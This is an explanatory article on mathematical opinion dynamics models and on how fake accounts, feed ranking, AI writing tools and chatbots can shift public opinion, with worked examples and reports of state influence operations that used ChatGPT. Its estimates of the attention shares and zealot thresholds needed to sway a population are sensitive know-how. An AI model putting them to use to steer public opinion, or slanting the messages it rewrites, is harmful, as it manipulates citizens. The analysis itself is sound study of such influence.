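# Opinion dynamics models and the influence of AI persuasion, coordinated accounts and feed algorithms on public opinion

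## Opinion models and the ways one organisation can enter them

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they hear from one another. A model consists of a group of people, a description of who listens to whom, and a rule for how each person revises an opinion after listening. Social psychologists developed early versions for small groups in the 1950s. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have since built their own, often using different words for the same thing. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) attributes much of the field's fragmentation to this inconsistent terminology.

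The same arithmetic works for three people in a room and for millions of users on a platform, so it offers a way to reason about governments, political consultancies and technology companies that want to push opinion in one direction. A model can predict how far one such organisation would move a population, and how much of the shift would remain after it stopped, but only if people update their views by the rule the model assumes. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

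In most of what follows, an opinion is a person's position on one question, expressed as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Pollsters use coarser scales. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists yes/no answers, five-point scales from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the eleven-point scale of the European Social Survey. All of these fit onto the range from 0 to 1, where a move of 0.01 is one percentage point. The number can also represent a belief or a behaviour. In the highway driving example from *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017), an "opinion" could be a belief about how fast cars go on average, a judgement of how good or bad that speed is, or the speed at which someone actually drives.

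In these models, a social network is a set of people and the influence weights between them. An influence weight is the share of attention one person gives to another when updating an opinion. Each person's weights, including the weight on their own current view, add up to 1. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes influence as a finite resource and compares it to a stock of chips that each person hands out, keeping some back. Weights need not be mutual, so a celebrity's followers may give the celebrity a lot of weight and get none in return. Because the total is fixed, an organisation that gains a share of someone's attention reduces the weight that person gives to other people or to their own view.

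### The DeGroot model

The simplest updating rule is repeated averaging. At each step, every person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they have just heard, their own included. In symbols,

x(t+1) = W x(t)

where x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t, and W is a table of influence weights with one row per person. The row for person i holds the weights that i gives to everybody, so that i's next opinion is wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

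The rule is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces it to the social psychologist John French. In French's 1956 version, people average all the opinions they can see, giving each equal weight. French wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to steer the group. He stated several conditions for agreement without proving them. The mathematician Frank Harary supplied corrections and proofs, some of them in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). DeGroot instead wanted a procedure by which experts with different probability estimates could settle on one, and he allowed any weights.

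Three people in a line are enough to show how the rule works. A and C never hear each other, and both hear B. The weight rows are:

- A: (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- B: (0.25, 0.5, 0.25)
- C: (0, 0.5, 0.5)

A gives equal weight to A's own opinion and B's, while B gives half the weight to B's own opinion and a quarter to each neighbour's. Suppose A starts fully in favour and the other two fully against.

| Step | A | B | C |
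|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gap between A and C halves at every step, and the group's opinions approach 0.25. This is the equilibrium, the point where opinions would stop changing. The three never quite reach it, so Harary treated people as agreed once their opinions came within some small distance of each other.

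The final opinion is 0.25 because averaging doesn't change the sum of a quarter of A's opinion, half of B's and a quarter of C's. After one round, A's old opinion contributes to this sum through A's new opinion (¼ × 0.5) and through B's (½ × 0.25), so its total weight is still ¼. The same calculation gives ½ for B and ¼ for C. The sum therefore stays fixed as the opinions converge, and the final common opinion must equal it. If B had been the only supporter, the group would have reached 0.5 in a single step.

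B counts double because two people each give B half their attention. Golub (2025) writes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that "influence comes from being listened to", and it helps if the listeners are influential themselves. Even a single link from a very central person can be enough. How much people trust themselves also matters. In French's original equal-weight version of the same line, B gives a third to each person, B included, and Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate final shares of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. B has less influence on the outcome in this version, despite having the same position in the line, because B gives less weight to B's own view.

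People can reach agreement without all hearing one another, because opinions travel along chains. If B listens to A and C listens to B, A's view reaches C one step later than it reaches B. The group always reaches consensus if a chain of listening leads from every person to every other and everyone gives some weight to their own opinion. Without the second condition, two people who each fully adopt the other's view could swap opinions for ever. Harary also covered networks in which listening runs only one way. He looked for subgroups whose members influence one another but are not influenced by anyone outside. If there is exactly one such subgroup, its common opinion eventually becomes everyone's, however extreme the others were at the start. If there are two or more, everyone agrees only if those subgroups happen to reach the same opinion.

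The model predicts too much consensus. Real populations stay divided for decades on questions they discuss constantly. The psychologist Robert Abelson, who had worked on averaging models himself, wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that studies of communities kept finding. Flache and colleagues point out that the prediction is less implausible than it looks, since people overlook the many issues a society no longer argues about because it already agrees on them.

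Later modellers changed the rule. In anchored averaging, also called the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people keep some weight on their original opinion at every step, so differences remain. In copying models, of which the voter model is the standard case, each person holds one of two opinions and adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. In threshold models, a person switches once enough of their contacts have. In bounded-confidence models, people average only with those whose views are close to their own.

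### Four ways in

An organisation can enter such a network in four ways, and each corresponds to a different change in the DeGroot equation.

The organisation can run accounts, which adds participants to the network. These are usually stubborn agents, which influence others but never change their own opinion (physicists call them zealots). If C gives a tenth of their attention to a fake account that always argues in favour, the account's view reaches C at once, B a step later and A a step after that. This happens only because C gives the account some weight. A thousand accounts that no real person gives any weight would leave every real person's row unchanged.

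An organisation that runs a platform can change the weights themselves through feed ranking, the automatic choice of which posts each user sees and in what order. Suppose the platform shows B more of A and less of C, so that B's row becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The final shares are then 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the group settles at 0.4 instead of 0.25, even though nobody has lied or joined the conversation.

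The organisation can alter messages in transit. The people and the weights stay the same, but the message received differs from what the sender meant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models this by having others perceive each opinion x as a transformed value f(x). If a writing assistant turns C's flat opposition (0) into something milder (0.2), B moves to 0.3 in the first step instead of 0.25. The paper's real examples are LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which ran for more than two years before LinkedIn withdrew it, YouTube's automatic video summaries, and the explanations that the platform X offers beneath other people's posts.

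Finally, the organisation can talk to people directly, for example through a chatbot. This gives its own source a share of each person's attention and reduces everyone else's share. In the model, this looks much like running an account. But a fake account has to pass for an ordinary person and compete with other posts for attention, whereas someone who opens a chatbot has already decided to listen.

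Different organisations control these routes. Almost anyone can run accounts, and states often hire firms to do it. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) attributes the Doppelgänger operation to the Russian state and names the companies Social Design Agency and Structura as its operators. AI developers supply tools for such operations, willingly or not. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the two operations between them promoted fake journalists and ran a sham think tank that spread anti-Ukraine propaganda.

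Only the platform ranks the feed. Outsiders can try to game the ranking, or bypass it by posting in busy, unrelated conversations, as Doppelgänger's operators did. Control over messages in transit is split between the platform, which decides where the AI tool appears and writes its instructions, and the AI developer, which trains the underlying model and may leave leanings in it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a slant on abortion in X's explanation feature and traced it to one guideline that X had given the model, so the platform had the decisive influence in that case.

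It is mostly the developers of popular AI assistants who can converse directly with large numbers of people. A state or a campaign firm can build a chatbot on someone else's model, but then it has to find its own audience. It can also try to get its material into the answers that other companies' chatbots give. Alethea warns that Doppelgänger's fabricated news articles are already in Google's index, where chatbots may find and cite them.

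### Reach and durability

A campaign's reach has two parts: how many people it moves, and how far it moves the population's average opinion. Both are needed because the average alone can't distinguish a campaign that shifts one person in a hundred by ten percentage points from one that shifts one person in ten by a single point. Each moves the average by a tenth of a point. Both parts are always measured against what opinion would have been without the campaign. A modeller can find this by running the model with and without the campaign, while a field researcher needs a control group.

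Advertisers use "reach" differently, to mean the number of people who see a message, which is much easier to buy. Doppelgänger shows that a large volume of posts can have little effect. In three days of October 2026, by Alethea's estimate, more than 1,000 amplifier accounts produced at least 150,000 quote-posts promoting the work of some 50 fake personas, but the individual posts drew little authentic engagement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a similar case, in which a Russia-linked group used ChatGPT to build a bogus research institute with papers, an index and real experts who had never agreed to appear. Few people saw the institute's posts, so its reach was small even in the advertiser's sense.

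Durability is the share of the change that remains at a stated time after the campaign stops. If average support is four points higher on the last day of a campaign and one point higher eight weeks later, durability at eight weeks is 25 per cent. A durability figure needs a stated time because the same campaign might score 60 per cent after a week.

The DeGroot model gives strange results for durability because nothing in its rule pulls people back to their earlier opinions. If a campaign raises A's opinion by 0.4 once and then stops, the group's average rises by 0.13 immediately and settles at 0.1 above where it would have been, a durability of 75 per cent. If the campaign pushes B instead, the average keeps rising after the campaign ends, to 0.2 above where it would have been, a durability of 150 per cent. Taken literally, the model implies that one well-placed push has a permanent effect.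 Anchored averaging gives a different answer, so the choice of model largely determines the estimate of durability before any data are collected.

Both quantities concern what people believe, but influence campaigns often change other things, such as what people say in public. Starnini and colleagues note that publicly expressed opinions can be more extreme than private ones, as a bargaining move, or milder, because of a taboo or pressure to conform. A tool that rewrites posts changes the public text immediately but may not change the author's opinion. Campaigns can also change which subjects people talk about. The DeGroot equation cannot represent this change, because x records a position on one question and not how often the question comes up.

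People describing influence operations easily move between claims about what the public discusses and claims about what it thinks. Alethea sees the danger of Doppelgänger in its reusable infrastructure for keeping certain stories in circulation, which is a claim about discussion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. A campaign that doubled the talk about military aid without changing anyone's view of it would have a reach of zero, but it could still affect an election if some voters then chose their candidate on that issue rather than another.

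## A source that never changes its mind, when people average

The same line of three people now starts fully against (0), and C gives a tenth of their attention to an account that always argues in favour (1). C's row becomes 0.5 for B, 0.4 for C's own current view and 0.1 for the account. A and B never see the account, but under the DeGroot rule of repeated averaging, all three still converge to 1. The account keeps pulling C upwards and only B holds C back. But B also moves towards C, and A towards B, so no one keeps a fixed view against the account. The distance between the group and the account halves about every 31 steps.

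If C gives the account a hundredth of their attention instead, the halving takes about 280 steps. The end point is still 1.

The same happens in any network where everybody hears a single stubborn agent, directly or through others. This is Harary's result for one-way listening, with a subgroup of one. Proskurnikov and Tempo add that whether opinions converge depends only on who listens to whom, not on the sizes of the weights. *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation* (Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo, 2019) reaches the same end state in a model where opinions change continuously. The whole network agrees at 0 until one member develops a lasting bias towards a new position. This member's contacts still influence them, but eventually everybody holds the new position. The member's place in the network affects only how closely the others follow along the way.

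The arithmetic for a large population is short. Suppose everyone gives a share ε of their attention to a source at position s, and the rest to one another, evenly enough that each person receives as much attention from others as they give. The average opinion m then follows

m(t+1) = (1−ε) m(t) + εs

and its distance from s shrinks by the factor 1−ε at each step. With ε = 0.02 the distance halves every 34 steps, and with ε = 0.001 every 693. The model has no calendar, so a step could be a day or a year. Still, a rule under which a source with a thousandth of everyone's attention eventually converts the whole country is probably missing something.

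### People who keep part of their first opinion

The standard repair is anchored averaging, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. With λ as the weight on a person's original opinion, the rule is:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1−λ) × (the weighted average of the opinions i hears at step t)

The weight λ is a person's anchoring and can differ between people. At λ = 0 the rule is DeGroot's, and at λ = 1 the person is a stubborn agent. Some papers define λ the opposite way. Shirzadi and colleagues use it for susceptibility, so a high value in their work means an open-minded person.

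The anchor's meaning is also open to interpretation. Shirzadi and colleagues treat it as a private opinion that never changes, while the opinion that moves is the one a person expresses in public. *Opinion maximization in social networks* (Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2013) explains why people would express such an opinion. Each person incurs one penalty for speaking against their private opinion and another for disagreeing with their contacts, and both grow with the square of the gap. The weighted average in the model is the opinion that minimizes the total penalty. On this reading, a campaign changes what people say but not what they privately think. One can also read x as belief and the anchor as upbringing, interests or memory. The equations are the same either way, so a predicted shift of ten points could be a shift in what people say or in what they believe.

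Now add the source. Everyone has the same λ, and ε is the source's share of a person's outside attention, meaning the part that does not go to the anchor. If the average starts at m₀, it follows

m(t+1) = λm₀ + (1−λ)[(1−ε) m(t) + εs]

At equilibrium the average stops moving, so m(t+1) and m(t) are the same number, m*. Collecting the terms in m* gives

m* [λ + (1−λ)ε] = λm₀ + (1−λ)εs

The final average is therefore a compromise between m₀, with weight λ, and s, with weight (1−λ)ε. Subtracting m₀ gives the shift:

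m* − m₀ = (1−λ)ε(s − m₀) / (λ + (1−λ)ε)

In this result, the attention people give one another passes influence along but adds none of its own.

Suppose opinion starts evenly balanced (m₀ = 0.5), the source is fully in favour (s = 1), and it gets 2 per cent of everyone's outside attention (ε = 0.02).

| Anchoring λ | Shift after one step | Shift at equilibrium | Steps to cover half the distance |
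|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.0095 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 2 |

The first-step shifts are nearly alike, between 0.7 and 1 percentage point, but the final shifts range from 2 to 50 points. They diverge because after the first step people keep hearing the source directly and also hear it through each other, and anchoring weakens the message each time someone passes it on. The final shift is about 14 times the first at λ = 0.05, but only about three times at λ = 0.3. An experimenter who measured only the source's immediate effect could easily fail to tell these populations apart.

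Anchoring also determines how much a source gains from extra attention. If the source doubles its share to 4 per cent, the final shift at λ = 0.3 nearly doubles, from 2.2 points to 4.3. At λ = 0.05 it rises from 14 points to 22. At λ = 0 everyone eventually adopts the source's position with either share, so the extra attention only speeds up the conversion. A source needs about 5 per cent of outside attention to move the average halfway to its own position when λ is 0.05, and 43 per cent when λ is 0.3. No ordinary news outlet or network of accounts is likely to hold that much of everybody's outside attention.

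Strongly anchored populations settle sooner, as the last column shows, because their opinions have less distance to move and the influence people pass to one another fades faster. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, derives the same effect for networks of any shape, but warns against treating the model's speed as the speed of real-world influence without supporting data.

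### Why nobody can simply look up λ

The model's answer depends largely on λ, but final opinions alone are not enough to estimate it. The equilibrium depends on λ and ε only through the ratio (1−λ)ε/λ, so a shift of 14 points fits equally well with a weakly anchored population (λ = 0.05) that gives the source 2 per cent of its attention and a strongly anchored one (λ = 0.3) that gives it 16 per cent. Telling the two apart requires either a good measurement of attention or a record of how opinion moved before it reached equilibrium.

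Survey answers are often too coarse for such a record. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) studies the case where researchers see only a yes or a no, and a person answers yes once their opinion passes 0.5. Someone who moves from 0.1 to 0.4 has changed a good deal but still answers no.

Researchers cannot infer influence in some populations, however precisely they measure opinions. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* gives two examples. If everybody starts in agreement, they stay in agreement, and if everybody is fully anchored to their initial opinion, nobody moves. In both cases, any set of influence weights fits the data. Researchers therefore need people who disagree at the start and then partly change their minds.

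*Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) describes laboratory experiments in which Friedkin and Johnsen asked participants to divide chips among the people they had talked to, and used the piles to measure relative influence. Such experiments support the model for small and medium-sized groups. They do not give a value of λ for a national electorate hearing about a tax plan over several months, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same value as for a handful of people around a table.

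### Where an opinion comes from

These results are easier to see with another way of calculating the equilibrium, which Gionis and colleagues use. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) uses it too, and lets anchoring vary between people. To find A's final opinion, we place a token on A. With probability λ the token stops there, and we record A's original opinion. Otherwise it jumps to one of the people A listens to, each chosen with a probability equal to their influence weight, and the process repeats from there. If the token lands on a stubborn agent, it stops, and we record that agent's position. The average of the recorded numbers over many runs is A's final opinion. The token moves against the direction of influence because it traces opinions back to their origins.

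Without anchoring, only a stubborn agent can stop the token. A person's final opinion is then an average of the stubborn agents' positions, weighted by the chance that the token reaches each one first. Someone who gives equal weight to two opposed stubborn agents ends up halfway between them. If there is only one stubborn agent, every walk ends there, and a weak link to that agent only makes the walk longer. This is why a thousandth of everyone's attention was enough to bring them all to that agent's position.

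With anchoring, each person's original opinion acts like an additional stubborn agent that influences only that person. In a population of a million, the token can therefore stop at any of a million anchors or at the source. In the uniform population above, it reaches the source before any anchor in 28 per cent of walks at λ = 0.05 and in 4.5 per cent at λ = 0.3. Each shift in the table is the corresponding percentage multiplied by 0.5, the distance between the source and the starting average. Walks last 14 steps on average at λ = 0.05 and three at λ = 0.3, so influence rarely travels far in a strongly anchored population.

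The three people in the line show how influence fades with distance. Everyone starts at 0, and C gives the account a tenth of their outside attention, as before.

| Anchoring λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.3, the account moves the one person who hears it by 11 points and has almost no effect two links away. A source's position in the network affects the outcome only when people are anchored.

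*Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions* (2025) uses the walks to estimate how much one person's private opinion contributes to everybody's final opinion. It starts simulated walks from people chosen at random and counts how many stop at that person. Boudourides calculates how the network changes if one person becomes slightly more open to others. The effect grows with the gap between what that person hears and what they originally thought, and with how often other people's walks pass through them. If their contacts already share their original view, becoming more open has no effect.

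### Influential people who also listen

So far we have assumed that the source never changes its opinion. Most influential people, though, are swayed somewhat by their audience, and this feedback alone can protect a population that has no anchoring.

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models people who meet in pairs at random times. Usually both adopt the average of their two beliefs, though sometimes they disagree and neither moves. When a "forceful" person meets certain others, the forceful person keeps their belief and the other moves at least halfway towards it. The model assumes that "no man is an island", meaning that even a forceful person occasionally updates after hearing from somebody. Under this assumption the whole society ends in agreement, but the opinion it agrees on depends partly on the random order of meetings.

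Acemoglu and colleagues treat the average of people's starting beliefs as the truth and study the expected distance between it and the consensus. This distortion is at most the amount of forceful influence per person divided by the spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the society is. The gap is large when many routes connect any two people and small when society consists of clusters with few links between them. If a well-connected society grows while the number of forceful people and the influence of each stay fixed, the distortion approaches zero. Forceful people in such a society get their information from contacts who have heard from everyone, so their views become more moderate before they spread. In a clustered society, they mostly hear from people they have already influenced.

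How much a forceful person shifts the consensus can depend on where in the network their influence runs. Suppose two clusters of three people are joined by a single link, and one person is forceful. With nobody forceful, each person's starting opinion would count for a sixth of the consensus. If the forceful person's influence runs across the link between the clusters, they and the two others in their cluster each count for 1.25 times that share, and each person in the other cluster counts for 0.75 times. If the influence runs inside one cluster, the forceful person counts for 1.18 times an equal share and the person they influence for 0.82 times, while nobody else's share changes.

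Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when a large crowd following the DeGroot rule converges on the truth. Each person's opinion starts as the truth plus an independent error. As the crowd grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest share of influence held by any one person shrinks towards zero. If someone keeps a tenth of the influence however large the crowd becomes, a tenth of that person's error stays in the final opinion.

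When friendships are mutual and people weigh all their friends equally, a person's influence is their number of friends divided by the sum of everyone's friend counts. In a population of a million with 100 friends each on average, someone with 5,000 friends has fifty times the average influence, but that is still only 0.005 per cent of the total, too little to sway the population noticeably.

One-sided attention is much more dangerous. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, each person in the crowd gives a share a of their attention to a single leader and keeps the rest for their own view, while the leader gives a share b to the crowd. The leader's share of the final opinion is a/(a+b). If a and b are both 0.02, the leader supplies half of the consensus. If the leader listens a tenth as much (b = 0.002), the share rises to 91 per cent, and if the leader stops listening it is 100 per cent.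 The formula has the same form as the one for the anchored population, with b in place of λ, because the leader's willingness to listen limits its influence in the way that the crowd's attachment to its own views did there.

Influence can also build up indirectly. In one example, people stand in a long queue, and each gives 90 per cent of their attention to the person in front and 10 per cent to the person behind. The person at the front has nobody ahead, so they give the 90 per cent to their own view. Only one other person listens to them directly, yet they end up with 89 per cent of all the influence. To rule out cases like these, Golub and Jackson require that no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives, and that no small group confines its attention to a narrow slice of society. A crowd that meets both conditions converges on the truth as it grows.

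Neither theorem offers much reassurance about a deliberate campaign. Acemoglu and colleagues' result requires forceful people to listen sometimes, but an operator who runs an account to push one line has no reason to let it listen. Even listening is not a sufficient safeguard. In Baumann and colleagues' model, the biased member hears everyone else and still converts the network, because something keeps pulling that member back to the same position. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nothing pulls forceful people back to their earlier opinions once they have changed their minds.

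### Outside sources on real networks

*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) studies sources, such as a newspaper or a television channel, that reach people independently of their friends. When there is one source that never changes its opinion and everybody has the same number of friends, the paper's result is the shift formula above in different notation. For networks where people have different numbers of friends, it proves an upper and a lower limit. Simulations on a Facebook network of 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships, and on a Wikipedia network of 7,115 people, closely followed the equal-friends formula, although the number of friends varies in both networks.

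In *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs*, Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024) show mathematically that final opinions in large networks with randomly formed links cluster around those of the average network, provided that the partly stubborn people are well connected to the rest. Treating a population as uniform is therefore a reasonable simplification for some networks. It would fail if, for example, the source mainly reached a few people whom everyone else listened to.

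The weak point in Out and colleagues' model is the anchor, because a person's original opinion counts for as much as one friend's current opinion. People on the Facebook network have 44 friends on average, so λ is about 1/45, or 0.02. A source with 2 per cent of outside attention would then bring the average nearly halfway to its own position. Someone with 200 friends would have an anchor about a fifth as strong as someone with 40. This equal weighting is a common convention in computer science, and Gionis and colleagues also use it, but it is a modelling choice, not a finding about Facebook users. With λ = 0.3, the same theorem implies that the source barely matters.

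Out and colleagues also compare an immovable source with one that updates its opinion like any other member of the network, and find that the second has almost no effect. Their proof uses a property that Gionis and colleagues call surprising. When all ties are mutual, the average expressed opinion equals the average private opinion, whatever the shape of the network. A source that updates its opinion can therefore add no more than its own private opinion to the total, which makes it one more voice among 4,039. Out and colleagues conclude that the media need public scrutiny and peer pressure. The comparison is a little unfair because mutual ties require the source to listen to each follower as closely as the follower listens to it, which no broadcaster does.

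Their last variation removes the protection of anchoring. They let opinions settle, make each person's settled opinion their new anchor, and repeat the process, with the source always a fixed proportion above the current average. If the source stays 10 per cent above the average and carries as much weight with each person as that person's anchor, the average rises by 5 per cent every round. Starting from 0.5, it passes 0.9 in 13 rounds, however large the population is.

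A source that never moves also brings the population to its own position eventually if anchors reset. With λ = 0.3 and 2 per cent of attention going to the source, each round closes 4.5 per cent of the remaining distance. The first round moves opinion by only 2 points, but the distance halves every 15 rounds, and the population ends up where it would have without anchoring.

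## A source that never changes its mind, when people copy or switch

When people average their opinions, an opinion can move by a hundredth of the scale, but a referendum vote or a decision to join a strike can't change by degrees. For such questions, modellers put each person either against or in favour, and people change only by switching sides.

The simplest model of this type is the voter model, which Starnini and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by Holley and Liggett. At each step, one randomly chosen person copies a random neighbour's opinion. A round has as many steps as there are people, so each person gets one turn per round on average.

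In the voter model, someone with three supporters among ten neighbours has a 30 per cent chance of being a supporter after their next turn. These chances follow the same arithmetic as DeGroot opinions, but the outcomes differ. If 30 per cent of a fully connected population starts in favour and the rest against, DeGroot averaging leaves everyone at 0.3, whereas the voter model leaves everyone in favour in 30 per cent of runs and everyone against in the other 70 per cent. Reaching agreement takes a long time because only chance moves the population towards either side, and the average number of rounds grows in proportion to the population.

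Suppose some people are zealots, who never change their minds, and all of them are in favour. Copying among ordinary people leaves support unchanged on average, so only copying from the zealots shifts the balance. If zealots make up a thousandth of a well-mixed population, opposition halves about every 693 rounds, the same rate as in the averaging model when a source gets a thousandth of everyone's attention. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) notes that under plain copying, any fixed share of one-sided zealots, however small, wins over an infinite population. When there are zealots on both sides, the case Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) studied in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, neither side wins outright. If one-sided zealots leave before everyone agrees with them, support doesn't tend to return to its earlier level. On average it stays where it was when they left, but it drifts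 by chance until everyone is on one side.

### One zealot among infinitely many

The result for fixed shares doesn't cover a single person in an infinite population, because that person's share is effectively zero. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, solved this case for people on regular grids, where each person has two neighbours (a line), four (a square grid) or six (a cubic grid). Opinion starts evenly divided. Neighbours can convert his zealot, unlike a stubborn agent, but the zealot keeps returning to the favoured side unprompted.

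| Grid | Effect on a person at a fixed distance | Total shift grows with time t as | Rounds to cover a finite grid of N people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | won over; remaining gap shrinks as t^(−1/2) | t^(1/2) | N² |
| Square | won over; remaining gap shrinks as 1/ln t | t/ln t | N ln N |
| Cubic | partly moved; final effect falls as 1/distance | t | N |

On the line, the gap between a person's chance of being in favour and 100% halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. On the square grid, it halves roughly each time the number of rounds is squared. The gap after 10,000 rounds would shrink to half its size after about 100 million rounds and to a quarter after about 10^16.

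On the cubic grid, the zealot never wins everyone over. In one of Mobilia's worked cases, a person about three steps away ends up in favour with a probability of 51.7 per cent instead of 50. By the same formula, even a zealot whom nobody could convert would raise that probability by only 1.6 percentage points for someone ten steps away.

As with the token walks in the averaging model, we can trace a person's side back along the chain of people who copied one another. On a grid this trail is a random walk, and if it reaches the zealot, the person holds the zealot's side. A random walk on a line or a square grid is certain to reach any given point eventually. On a cubic grid the walk has so much more room to wander that it may never reach the zealot, and the farther away it starts, the more likely this is.

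The zealot's total effect grows fastest on the cubic grid, even though each individual is least affected there. On the line, the zealot is soon surrounded by people who agree, and only those at the edge of this group meet any opponents. Supporters are more scattered on the cubic grid, so more of them meet opponents.

Real populations are finite, so a trail of copied opinions cannot lead away from the zealot for ever. If the network is connected, a single immovable zealot eventually converts everyone, and the network's shape determines only how long that takes. For a million people, Mobilia's times, also reported in *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012), are about 10^12 rounds on a line, 14 million on a square grid and one million on a cubic grid, ignoring constant factors. At one round a day, a million rounds is more than 2,700 years. Social networks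 are closer to the cubic grid than to the square one, because the number of people within a few steps of anyone grows so quickly. So over any period that matters to a campaign, a lone zealot with an ordinary number of contacts has almost no effect on a large population. This conclusion does not extend to a zealot with a million followers, because no grid describes that case.

### Thresholds

Under plain copying, twice as many zealots do the same job twice as fast. A tipping point appears only when people want more than one contact's word. Suppose each person consults two random contacts and switches only if both are on the other side. Let n be total support and z the zealots' share of the population. Opponents then switch at the rate (1−n)n², and converts switch back at the rate (n−z)(1−n)². Short of unanimity, support stops moving when the two are equal, which means

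2n² − (1+z)n + z = 0

This equation has a solution only if z is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2 per cent. If z is larger, support rises until everyone has switched.

| Zealots' share | Final support, zealots included |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 17% | 27% |
| 18% | 100% |

When 10 per cent of people are zealots, an opponent who consults two people meets two supporters about 1 time in 100, while a convert meets two opponents about 80 times in 100, so converts soon revert. *Breaking coexistence* generalises this rule by making the chance of switching proportional to the share of people who hold the other view, raised to a power q. Plain copying is q = 1, and consulting two people is q = 2. The paper finds a critical share of one-sided zealots only when q is greater than 1.

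In this model, if the zealots leave after more than half of the others have adopted their opinion, the rest adopt it too. If the zealots leave earlier, support for it falls back to zero.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found a lower threshold in a model where people can hold both opinions while changing sides. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random neighbour, choosing at random if the speaker holds both. If the listener already holds that opinion, the speaker and listener both drop any other. If not, the listener adds it. An opponent therefore has to hear the new opinion twice, with no exchange in between that restores the old one.

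Everyone starts with the old opinion except a committed minority, who hold the new one and never change their minds. The threshold is a minority of 9.79 per cent of the population. Just below it, about 65 per cent of the population still holds only the old opinion, and just above it nobody does. In a finite population, even a smaller minority eventually wins by chance, but the wait grows exponentially with the number of people, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the threshold, doubling the population adds only a fixed amount of time. Simulations on random networks and on networks with a few very well-connected members gave similar results.

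Xie and colleagues mention the American civil-rights movement as a historical precedent, saying it started shortly after African Americans passed 10 per cent of the population. This is weak support for a threshold, because it is a single coincidence of dates and because a demographic group is not the same as a group of activists.

### The name game

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a threshold in human groups. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members of a group at random and showed them a picture of a face, which was the same in every round. Both partners typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw the name their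 partner had typed, but they weren't told who the partner was or how large the group was.

Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, who looked like any other players, then all began entering a different name and kept doing so until the end. The researchers deliberately varied only the confederates' share of the group.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name in the final round. In each of the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, a majority adopted the new name. Take-up was between 72 and 100 per cent where the minority was 25 to 27 per cent, and complete at 31 per cent. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so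 the results from these ten groups put the threshold between those figures but don't show exactly where.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a figure in this range. In their model, players remember the last 12 names they saw and type the most common one. If everyone except the confederates still uses the old name, a player needs to see the new name at least seven times out of 12 to switch. By my calculation, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,500 when confederates make up 15 per cent of the group. At 25 per cent it is about 1 in 70, often enough for converts to meet and reinforce one another before they revert. The model's rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of players' choices.

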